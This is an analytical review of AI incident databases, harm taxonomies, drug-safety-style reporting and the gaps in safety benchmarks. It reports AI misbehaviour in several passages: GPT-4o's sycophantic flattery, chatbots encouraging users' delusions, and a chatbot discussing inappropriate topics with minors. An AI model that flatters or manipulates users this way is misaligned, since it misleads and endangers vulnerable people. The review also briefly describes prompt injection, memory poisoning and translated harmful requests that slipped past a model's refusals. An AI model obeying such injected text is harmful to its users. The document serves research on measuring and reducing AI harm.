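MIT also avoids much of the labor by using a language model to read the reports on each incident and rate the severity of every type of harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT says the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. Recoding the whole database after adding a category should therefore take little work, whereas volunteers would have to reread every case. But the model can only use what the reports contain, and their quality varies.

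Incidents can also show how harm happens. CSET used the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms of harm, including failures of human oversight and what CSET calls integration harms. Developers are unlikely to fix either by changing the model alone, and a red team testing a chatbot in isolation would probably miss both. Many of the incidents involved single-purpose systems, and CSET concluded that the risk of harm had so far been only weakly related to a model's capability.

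### Collecting reports from the people affected

A taxonomy built from these databases still depends on what journalists noticed. Dai and colleagues want to hear from the affected people directly. Their proposal, aggregated individual reporting, has three components:

- People who interact with a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
- Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
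- Certain findings lead to action.

One example is a hospital's AI scribe. Clinicians report its mistakes, attaching the text it produced and their edits, and the hospital groups similar reports. If the reports showed that the scribe tends to make errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital could tell the developer and warn its own staff. The developer, a regulator or a charity could also run such a scheme. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix problems, but it can also hide the findings. An outside group can apply public or legal pressure but has little information beyond the reports.

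AI incident databases are much harder to learn from in this way because they cover every kind of AI system. Dai and colleagues point to an AI Incident Database entry about New Orleans police using facial-recognition software that the city had banned. The harm lay in the police department's decision to use the software, so the entry contains little information about how the software performs. They argue that thousands of such entries can be used to count events by type and severity, but not for much more. By contrast, a few hundred reports about a single AI scribe could show when it fails.

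Analyzing reports together matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Researchers who analyzed the complaints together have found troubling patterns, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from them. They give vaccine safety as an example where aggregation worked. Doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It became clear that the added risk was concentrated in younger men only when researchers analyzed the reports in VAERS, the US vaccine database.

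Social media served a similar purpose during the sycophancy episode, but only by luck. Sycophantic replies were funny or alarming, almost any user could produce one, and OpenAI could see from likes and reposts how many people agreed. News of a fault that affected a small group and made a dull screenshot might never have spread. Dai and colleagues contrast the episode with the Reddit threads about delusions, which led to magazine stories but no quick fix. They say OpenAI never published a post explicitly addressing the problem, but its October 2025 post, published before they wrote, covers psychosis, mania and delusional beliefs. That post came about six months after the threads, whereas the sycophancy rollback took days. Much of the difference is surely because OpenAI could return to an older version of GPT-4o but had no such remedy for problems that develop over weeks of conversation.

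Regular analysis might also have given an earlier warning. In a separate study of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, Jessica Dai and other colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They calculated that an analyst could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. OpenAI said in May 2025 that one of its biggest lessons from the rollback was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

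As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no mainstream AI system with a scheme that met their definition. They expect problems with the data because some people will try to game the system and many others won't bother to report or won't know they can. Developers may also ignore what the reports show. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

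### Turning incidents into test prompts

A category drawn from incidents is only useful to a red team if someone writes prompts for it. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) shows one way to do this. Kong first listed risks to children from five guides by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety groups. She then searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for words such as "child" and "teens". The search returned about 250 incidents, and she judged 90 of them relevant.

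Most of the 90 fell into categories that the experts had already named. Kong attributes this to databases tending to record extreme cases, which experts are also likely to think of. Her result is some evidence against the stronger claim that incidents reveal whole categories of harm that experts miss. In her study, the incidents were more useful for filling in the details of categories she already had.

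For the education category, Kong took 13 incidents in which a person had interacted with an AI system. She gave a small language model the title and description of each and asked for five harmful requests that the student had probably made. This produced 65 unsafe prompts, 37 of them about cheating. The model also wrote 65 harmless prompts for comparison. Kong ran all 130 through three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's software for flagging unsafe messages. Each version caught 31 to 33 of the 65 unsafe prompts, or 48% to 51%. None of them flagged a request for the answers to some science questions before an exam.

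The result probably reflects the categories more than the quality of the software. None of the hazard categories that Meta trained Llama Guard to detect covers cheating at school, so by its own rules the software was often right to let these prompts through. Kong found a gap in the list, as supporters of incident-based categories would hope. Whether Meta should fill it depends on whether cheating belongs in the same filter as violent crime. Kong acknowledges that "unsafe" needs a more precise definition and wants educators to help write it.

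Another weakness of the method is that incident records rarely include what the user typed, so the language model had to guess, and five guesses about one incident are likely to resemble one another. Developers can avoid this guessing because they have the conversations. OpenAI tests its models on anonymized chats that users had flagged as containing factual errors. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. The second measure is like checking whether a drug's known side effect has gone away.

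### Does this approach only look backward?

The obvious objection is that a list of recorded harms is always at least one harm behind. Supporters have two replies.

Incidents don't have to end in injury to be recorded. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, and the OECD's monitor tracks hazards. Abercrombie and colleagues have coders mark a harm as "actual" if the sources state that it occurred, and as "potential" if they suggest it is reasonably likely to occur. A chatbot that praises someone for stopping their medication would count even if the person ignored it.

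The second reply is that lists can change. Abercrombie and colleagues expect to keep revising theirs, mostly by adding specific harms within the nine types. MIT's three additions show that others can extend a finished framework. CSET argues that good incident reporting would help people identify new risks as they emerge.

Revision can be slow, however. OpenAI announced its two new baseline categories six months after the sycophancy rollback. That is quick by the standards of drug regulation, but by then OpenAI had replaced its main product with GPT-5, and the new tests weren't ready when it released the August version of that model.

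Near misses also have to be noticed before anyone can report them. A patient who finds a false statement in her medical record has good reason to complain, but someone who gets a chatbot to give useful advice on making a weapon does not, and nobody else may know that it happened. Because the person most likely to witness this kind of failure is trying to cause it, the record will tend to be thinnest for the deliberate misuse that developers' own tests concentrate on.

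MIT's scale can't capture slow harms such as job losses, because it rates one incident at a time and these harms build up over many events. CSET found a weak link between capability and harm, but only for systems that had caused harm by the time of the study, many of them simple. This doesn't show that the link will stay weak as models become much more capable.

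## The case for treating AI incident reports like drug-safety reports

Supporters of the third view agree that expert lists miss some harms and that reports can reveal them. But they don't think reports alone show which harms are common, which are growing or which were caused by an AI system. They want analysts to group similar reports, compare each group with what they would expect anyway, and investigate the patterns that stand out.

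Counting reports isn't enough because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, a count depends on how much people use a system, how often its use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Reports about a chatbot could double because twice as many people use it, because it causes harm twice as often, or because one famous case made journalists look for others.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based count, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was only 0.12. A close match was unlikely because the database's counts weren't limited to California, but anyone relying on them would have learned almost nothing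 about when collisions rose or fell. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote both papers, is from the nonprofit that runs the database.

### From pharmacovigilance to algorithmovigilance

Peter Embí, an American medical informatics researcher, coined the word "algorithmovigilance". In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, he recalls that when someone at a meeting asked how the field would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning, he answered that it would need something like pharmacovigilance. He developed the idea in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*, which focused on bias in healthcare algorithms, according to the Regenstrief Institute, which he led at the time. In slides for a US government advisory committee, Embí (2024) defined the term as the methods and activities for the "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention of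 adverse effects of algorithms in health care", which closely follows the WHO's definition of pharmacovigilance.

Medical researchers now use the term without much explanation. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (Scaldaferri, Puca and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the things the planned AI tools will need, next to items such as external validation.

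Balendran and colleagues filled in more of the method. They took five drug-safety practices and proposed a version of each for AI in healthcare.

| Practice | For drugs | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies of larger and more varied groups of patients, plus periodic safety reports | Tests on later data and at other hospitals, plus studies of how staff and patients get on with the system |
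| Case reports | Anyone can report a suspected reaction | Anyone in contact with the system can report an "adverse AI-system reaction", giving the software version, the hardware and the events leading up to it |
| Data standards | A common report format and MedDRA terms | Common terms for data, models and test results |
| Causality assessment | Stopping or restarting the drug, then grading how likely it is to be the cause | Reproducing the error, then finding out which part of the system produced it |
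| Sharing of findings | Product information that lists side effects by seriousness and frequency | A similar document for each AI system, a plain version for patients and a public database |

On this view, a harm taxonomy should come from the kind of list described in the last row. Each AI system would have its own list of harms, with how often each one occurs in real use. A hospital could calculate these frequencies for an AI scribe because it knows how many appointments the scribe transcribed, but nobody outside OpenAI could calculate them for ChatGPT.

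Balendran and colleagues also think that current monitoring is too narrow. Hospitals that monitor their AI systems mostly run automatic checks for changes in the data or the error rate. These checks can miss problems in how people work with a system, so the paper cites a study of how an AI tool for detecting eye disease affected nurses' decisions in Thai clinics. The checks can also detect a change without identifying its cause, and staff may then switch off a system they could have fixed. However, the argument is by analogy, and the paper doesn't test whether hospitals that adopt the five practices have fewer harms.

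### The California Report and the epidemiologists

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three senior academics and policy researchers to help the state decide how to govern generative AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on adverse event reporting. In the chapter's main argument, a regulator can collect reports of death, injury, damaged property or lost money without having to predict what will cause them. The list of harm categories can therefore stay short while the list of known causes grows.

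Bommasani and colleagues also expect companies to fix problems sooner when reports reveal them, and expect government and industry to share more information. They expect the costs to be low because a company only has to file a report when something goes wrong. Their evidence on costs is mixed, since they cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory scheme will cost billions of dollars over ten years.

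The California Report recommends starting with a tightly defined set of reportable harms, because low-value reports have overwhelmed regulators in other fields. But a narrow definition will also exclude many of the unexpected harms that reporting is meant to uncover. The California Report would therefore require developers to report harms and let users do so voluntarily. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) divides the two more explicitly, with mandatory reports covering a few severe events and voluntary reports covering less serious harms. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the California Report, so the two endorsements are not independent.

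The California Report suggests that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its model thoroughly before release and published a summary. This fits badly with the drug analogy, because drug companies get no such exemption after a successful trial. Regulators collect reports to catch what trials miss.

Several papers from 2026 borrow from epidemiology more broadly. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI systems to pathogens because in both cases nobody knows exactly how many people are exposed, and reporting is patchy. They estimate trends in use and in harm separately before comparing them. Abraham and colleagues adapt the phases that health agencies used during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as rapid expansion, to types of AI incident. They want expert panels to make the final decision on phases because their statistical models couldn't assign them reliably from news-based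 data.

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, start from air pollution research. They object to studies that measure AI's effects in a single short task, which they compare to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. They also object to studies based only on companies' usage data, because these leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, and they compare this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

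### How much is an AI system like a drug?

Pharmacovigilance can detect a harm before anyone can explain it. Balendran and colleagues point out that doctors prescribe some drugs widely without fully understanding how they work, and they cite research on new mechanisms of action for paracetamol. The common objection that AI models are too opaque for this kind of oversight is therefore not reason alone to reject the analogy, and other differences between AI and drugs matter more.

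A drug's active ingredient stays the same for as long as the drug is on sale, so analysts can add up reports over decades. An AI product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within a week, whereas the FDA publishes potential signals only once a quarter. Model changes weaken signal detection because pooling reports across versions dilutes the signal from a fault in one version, while separating them may leave too few reports about each. Report forms therefore need to record the version, much as drug reports record the batch number.

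Frequent changes to AI systems do help researchers work out causes. If complaints begin when a company releases an update and stop when it restores the old version, the update is probably the cause. Parikh and colleagues similarly want researchers to use changes in safety filters as natural experiments. A developer can also act on a finding much faster than a drug company can reformulate a pill. Medical AI is more like a drug because, as Balendran and colleagues wrote in 2024, regulators had mostly approved only "locked" systems, which don't keep learning after approval.

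Drugs also come in doses, and if patients who take 40 milligrams have more side effects than patients who take 20, the drug is more likely to be the cause. Hours of use could serve as a rough dose for a chatbot, but the chatbot adapts to each user, so an hour of use differs from person to person. Parikh and colleagues add that moderate use might be beneficial and heavy use harmful. Comparisons by dose would still be possible but harder to interpret.

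A drug is normally approved to treat a particular condition, called its indication, so analysts have some idea which illnesses its patients would have anyway. People use a general-purpose AI model for homework, programming, companionship and medical advice. This variety of uses weakens disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. A companion chatbot will attract more reports of emotional distress than a coding assistant, even if it never makes anyone feel worse. Drug analysts have a similar problem with antidepressants, whose users were often depressed to begin with. Asking people who file reports what they were using the AI system for would help.

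Drug researchers can use prescription or sales data to turn reports into rates. AI companies can measure use of their products in even more detail, but they publish little of that data. Use is harder to measure for models that anyone can download, because even the developer may not know who is running them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the websites hosting these models could publish download figures, though one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Surveys are another rough substitute. One that Parikh and colleagues analyzed found that 57% of US adults use generative AI for at least one personal purpose.

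People misuse drugs too, and European regulators count harm from misuse among a drug's adverse reactions. But someone who misuses a drug usually harms themselves, whereas someone who makes a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording of a person, usually harms somebody else. The user won't report the harm, and the victim may not know which tool made the deepfake. Recalls also stop working once people have copied the software. Uber suspended its self-driving tests at once after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. But Abraham and colleagues note that users copied deepfake software thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub, and no regulator can recall those copies. Misuse also makes findings harder to share, because a warning about a side effect helps patients, but a detailed account of how someone got around a model's safeguards could help the next attacker.

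AI systems can also harm people who have never used them. Parikh and colleagues call this ambient exposure, and their examples include an insurer using AI to decide a claim and a hospital using it to decide who waits longest in the emergency department. Thalidomide also harmed children who had never taken it, but their mothers could remember taking it. A person whose claim was rejected may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Ambient exposure therefore weakens spontaneous reporting, which depends on someone suspecting the product, and leaves researchers with few unexposed people for comparison. It also makes cases hard to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count harm from one model spread across many people or deployments as an unsolved problem.

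### What logs add

AI systems have a large advantage over drugs because their interactions often leave a written record. A patient may not remember which pill she took on which day, but a chatbot's log contains every word, and investigators can often run the same input again. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on delusions linked to chatbots, compares secure logs to an aircraft's flight recorder. Logs would make individual case reports more complete and allow active surveillance, in which analysts search existing records for problems instead of waiting for complaints.

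In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe software that looks for eight kinds of chatbot behavior that make psychological harm more likely. They argue that companies can't monitor the harm directly, because it may develop over many conversations and depends heavily on the person. In a test on replies that people had labeled, the best version of the software found 76% of the examples of each behavior on average, and 86% of its flags were correct. It first runs a classifier that needs little computing power, then sends only some replies to a language model for judgment. On a large set of real conversations, this cut the number of calls to the language model by 97%.

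As the paper's title suggests, this still measures risk. A log may show a chatbot encouraging a delusion, but it rarely shows whether the user ended up in hospital. Drug reports tend to have the opposite gap, because a doctor can see that the patient is ill but must work out the cause. Connecting a chat log to a medical record would fill both gaps but considerably reduce privacy. Balendran and colleagues say that monitoring medical AI already requires access to patients' records, whereas drug-safety studies can use data with the names removed.

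Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents occurred within the companies' own services, and monitors would probably do worse on harm that occurs after the user closes the chat window. Sidhu and colleagues expect that some widespread but subtle harms will be discovered only if the people affected report them.

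Researchers outside the companies usually can't see the logs. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), researchers had to ask people to share their own conversations. The paper calls for companies to share anonymized adverse events with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

### Vaccines, medical devices or aviation?

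Some proposals would extend existing drug-safety schemes to AI. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme to cover mental health harms from AI. Other proposals draw on different industries.

Gailmard and colleagues draw a lesson from vaccine safety monitoring. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs with a group of healthcare organizations, lets analysts recheck medical records as new data come in. Repeated checks find safety signals sooner than one large study, so they would suit a product that changes every few weeks. But the method works because the same records show who was vaccinated and who later fell ill. Outside hospitals, there are no comparable records linking people's use of AI to later harm.

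Medical devices are a closer match for many AI products. Devices come in versions, the outcome often depends on the person operating them, and the reporting rules already cover some malfunctions that hurt nobody. Gailmard and colleagues like the mix of mandatory and voluntary reports. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) calls for regulators to treat public chatbots as high-risk products, like medical devices, and for a public register of the harms they cause. The comparison works better for an AI scribe than for ChatGPT because a scribe, like a medical device, has an intended purpose.

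In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) suggest looking at how pesticide harms are reported as a guide for AI harms that spread beyond users. Pesticides can harm the farmworkers who spray them and the people who later eat the crops, so no single group sees all the damage. In the United States, farmworkers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies pass on information. AI may need a similar network, especially for ambient harms.

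Aviation's approach appeals to reformers because the industry learns from near misses, which by one estimate can be 300 times as common as harmful events. Pilots and other staff have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. They report to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports against them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, based partly on aviation's reporting systems.

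Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily to AI. The US railroad regulator copied it, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their products also cause harm in many industries, while aviation's reporting scheme covers only one. Wei and Heim add that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people stop volunteering information that could get them fined. Governments that want both may need separate systems.

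Collecting reports also does little good unless someone acts on them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) cites evidence that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. It also notes that accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

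## How far tested categories match recorded harms

If expert lists anticipated harm well, the categories developers test would closely match those in incident records. The ideal check would compare everything a developer tested in one AI system with everything that later went wrong with it. The closest studies instead compare incidents with the risks developers mention, with experts' rankings, or with the design of popular tests.

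### Stated risks and recorded incidents

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) gathered about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers publish these cards alongside their models to describe the models' uses and limits. The team had a language model extract and sort the risks that the cards mentioned, and sorted 869 cases from the AI Incident Database in the same way. To represent researchers' views of AI risk, they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks.

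Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and technical failures (37%). These two categories account for 27% and 24% of the incidents, so the developers' main worries were reasonable. The other five categories match less well:

| Category | Risks developers mention | Risks researchers mention | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
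| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The 4% figure reflects what people who upload models think to write in model cards, not what they test. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. Many of the rest were copies of one another. Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot, but the figure is weak evidence about the largest developers, whose safety tests concentrate on malicious use.

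A second comparison comes from computer security. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a top 10 list of security risks for software built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the project that produces the list, compared expert scores with records of things that had gone wrong in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks. Three language models then sorted 6,639 records into the same 20 categories, and a statistical model adjusted the counts for sorting errors.

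The expert and incident rankings agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20. Its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement to moderate agreement. The experts' top-ranked category was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads so that the model follows them. It ranked 12th among incidents, with a plausible range from 4th to 18th. Misinformation ranked second among incidents and 13th among experts. Both rankings put leaks of sensitive information near the top.

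Lambros and Wilson offer a reason for each large gap between the expert ranking and the incident data. Developers actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed. Experts ranked the poisoning of an AI agent's long-term memory fourth, but it came 16th among incidents, probably because the threat is too new to have left many records. The official 2026 list weights the expert vote three times as heavily as the incident data, and prompt injection is still at the top.

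Another 2,394 records, or 36%, fitted none of the 20 categories. Only 342 of the labeled records came from AIAAIC, so at least 2,052 of these came from catalogs of software vulnerabilities. The search picked up anything in those catalogs that mentioned AI, and many of these records are probably ordinary bugs. Lambros and Wilson describe the 2,394 records as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate, but that can't be true of most of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the list misses a third of AI harms.

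The same imbalance affects the main result. About 95% of the records come from vulnerability catalogs, which list flaws that attackers may never have used. Misinformation ranks so high largely because of the AIAAIC records, and Lambros and Wilson didn't measure the precision of the labels on those records.

### Harms that involve more than the model

Counting risks by category leaves out how the harm came about, which matters more to someone designing a test. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied how harm came about in 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two researchers labeled each incident with up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every failure that contributed. They discussed disagreements until they agreed.

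Failures in how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents, or 60%. Malicious use accounted for 198 of these. Failures in development and evaluation contributed to 118 incidents, including 56 in which the system made something up. Only 19 incidents involved adversarial prompts used to make a system misbehave, the failure that jailbreak tests are designed to detect. In most of the malicious cases, the attacker apparently had no safeguard to get around.

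The victims were mostly people who hadn't used the system. The most common category was harm to autonomy, which largely meant impersonation, such as scammers using deepfakes of executives to defraud their companies. In all but one case, this harm fell on someone other than the user. When users were harmed, the most common cause was a false statement by the system. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of what a model can do mostly protect its users, and that protecting everyone else requires studying how people use the model.

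Systems that produce text were involved in 219 of the incidents, and the other 280 involved images, video, audio or a mixture. A test that scores written replies, such as AILuminate, can't assess most of those 280.

However, Li and colleagues found that earlier taxonomies had missed only one of the 41 harms in the final taxonomy. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", and their example is magazines that closed their submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed the editors. Similarly, Kong found that most incidents involving children fell into categories that experts had already named. The mismatch seems to lie more in how much attention each harm gets than in whether taxonomies include it.

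One limit of the study is that the researchers assumed the worst when a report left the outcome unclear. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake. They also warn that the public may over-report sensational cases such as deepfakes, and that people hide unauthorized use of AI at work. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite pattern, with mostly unintended harm to the people using the system. Li and colleagues think generative AI explains the difference. If so, a test list drawn from older incidents would be a poor guide to newer systems.

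Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, applied a similar method to 1,331 incidents involving children. They took 1,143 of them from the OECD's automated monitor, a source that Li and colleagues had left out because nobody reviews its entries by hand. The most common harms to individual children were to dignity and identity (475 incidents, mostly sexualized images) and to mental health (409). Each incident got a single main failure:

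| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance and context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behavior | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm, for example in a school that hasn't set it up for children. The argument is plausible, but the study includes no benchmark results for the systems involved, so it can't show that any of them had passed.

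Two people independently labeled a sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failures. By Krippendorff's standard, both values support only tentative conclusions, and the second is barely high enough for those. The table's totals may be somewhat more reliable than these values suggest, since the confusions that Jiao and colleagues single out, such as between improper use and malicious use, seem to fall within one row.

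The boundaries between the rows are a bigger problem. The study counts its largest single failure category, "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), as a deployment failure. In one example from 2023, Snapchat's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A red team could have caught this in an afternoon by registering such an account and asking about those topics. Li and colleagues put a similar category under development and evaluation. Moving all 398 incidents to model behavior would raise that row to 594 and lower the deployment row to 381, reversing the headline result.

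Giving an incident a single label also hides how failures combine. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues code this as a reliability failure of the system, but they attribute the severity to the response, because no person had to confirm the alert before armed officers went in. An accuracy test would have counted the false alarm but would not have tested the response to it.

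### What safety benchmarks leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risk. Of these, 170 (81%) test for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger risks that researchers already expect. Five look at problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers have mostly ignored, such as models doing worse on unfamiliar data. Only two could reveal kinds of failure that nobody had predicted.

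The scoring is also narrow. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% use pass-or-fail rates as the main measure, and 68% use single exchanges with the model. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity thresholds. Slightly more than a third tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

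A pass rate is hard to connect to real events because it says nothing about how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of chatbot conversations to estimate what people ask. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, so it failed to refuse sexual prompts about seven times as often. Sexual content also made up 5.93% of real queries, compared with 0.05% for self-harm. By the formula, the model would wrongly comply with sexual requests in about 9 of every 1,000 queries and with self-harm requests in about 1 of every 100,000, roughly an 800-fold difference. (The paper gives a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow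 from its own formula.) The correction assumes that the model treats real requests as it treats test prompts. A reply about self-harm may also do far more damage than one about sexual content.

Estimating the losses that bad replies cause requires more than a benchmark's failure rate. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright failures would cost a medium-sized platform about $10,000 a year. They multiply the benchmark's failure rate by the share of queries that attempt this kind of attack, the number of queries per year, the chance that a rights holder sues, and the average damages. Only the failure rate comes from a benchmark, and the same percentage error in any of the other four numbers would change the estimate just as much.

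Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, explains why the omissions might follow a pattern. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers. Gaikwad's "threat-model coverage gap" is the distance between the population a threat model was written for and the population that uses the system. The argument has three steps:

1. A threat model reflects the people who wrote it, who today mostly work in English and assume Western laws and institutions.
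2. A test built from that threat model rarely turns up harms that the threat model leaves out.
3. Automated red teaming can't close the gap, because it searches harder for the listed harms and has no way of noticing that one is missing.

Other fields have also had mismatches between what was tested and what caused harm. In the early 1990s, the computer security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines. Academic cryptographers had been testing the mathematics of such systems, which was sound, but almost all the fraud came from faulty installation, bad software and staff procedures. In medicine, the FDA kept most women who could become pregnant out of early trials from 1977 to 1993, so the evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, were calibrated mainly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found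 that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad thinks incident reports help fill the gap after release but share the same bias, because the databases rely mostly on English-language news. A harm to Yoruba speakers in Nigeria would then appear in neither the list of tested categories nor the incident record, and the two could match perfectly despite missing it.

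Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful requests from the HarmBench test suite. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. It gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9.3%) when the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad calculates a probability of 0.0013 for a difference this large if the true rates were equal. That overstates the certainty, because the 375 attempts are the same 75 requests in five languages. A small language model judged the answers, and no native speaker checked them. The English result also reflects only one answer per request, and Angell and colleagues had found that testing this model with single answers misses many failures.

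The experiment supports the first step of the argument much better than the third. The harms were already in HarmBench, and translating the requests was enough to expose them. Someone had to decide to test other languages, but software can do the translation. Gaikwad cites an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in longer non-English conversations than in single English exchanges. To support the third step, Gaikwad would need a category of harm that local testers found and an automated search, given the same languages, did not. Gaikwad says the opposite result would refute the argument.

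### AI devices in the FDA's reports

The FDA's device database, MAUDE, already collects adverse event reports on AI-enabled medical devices, so these devices offer a preview of what a formal reporting system might reveal about AI more widely. Premarket tests of these devices leave many possible harms unexamined. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

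Few AI medical devices have any adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for 5.2% of devices cleared up to July 2023. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. A machine that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 63% of those reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That doesn't fit its own breakdown, in which the four largest product types make up only 82%. Either way, the reports provide almost no information about most AI devices on the market.

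Malfunctions made up 91% of the reports. The machine for identifying bacteria often named the wrong microbe, and the glucose monitor gave wrong readings, sometimes because the user had put in expired test strips. Two reports were classed as deaths, but neither report suggested that the monitor was to blame. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a serious problem, and the company traced the error to a human analyst. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event.

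Adverse event reports often leave it unclear whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. The AI may have contributed to the event in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to judge.

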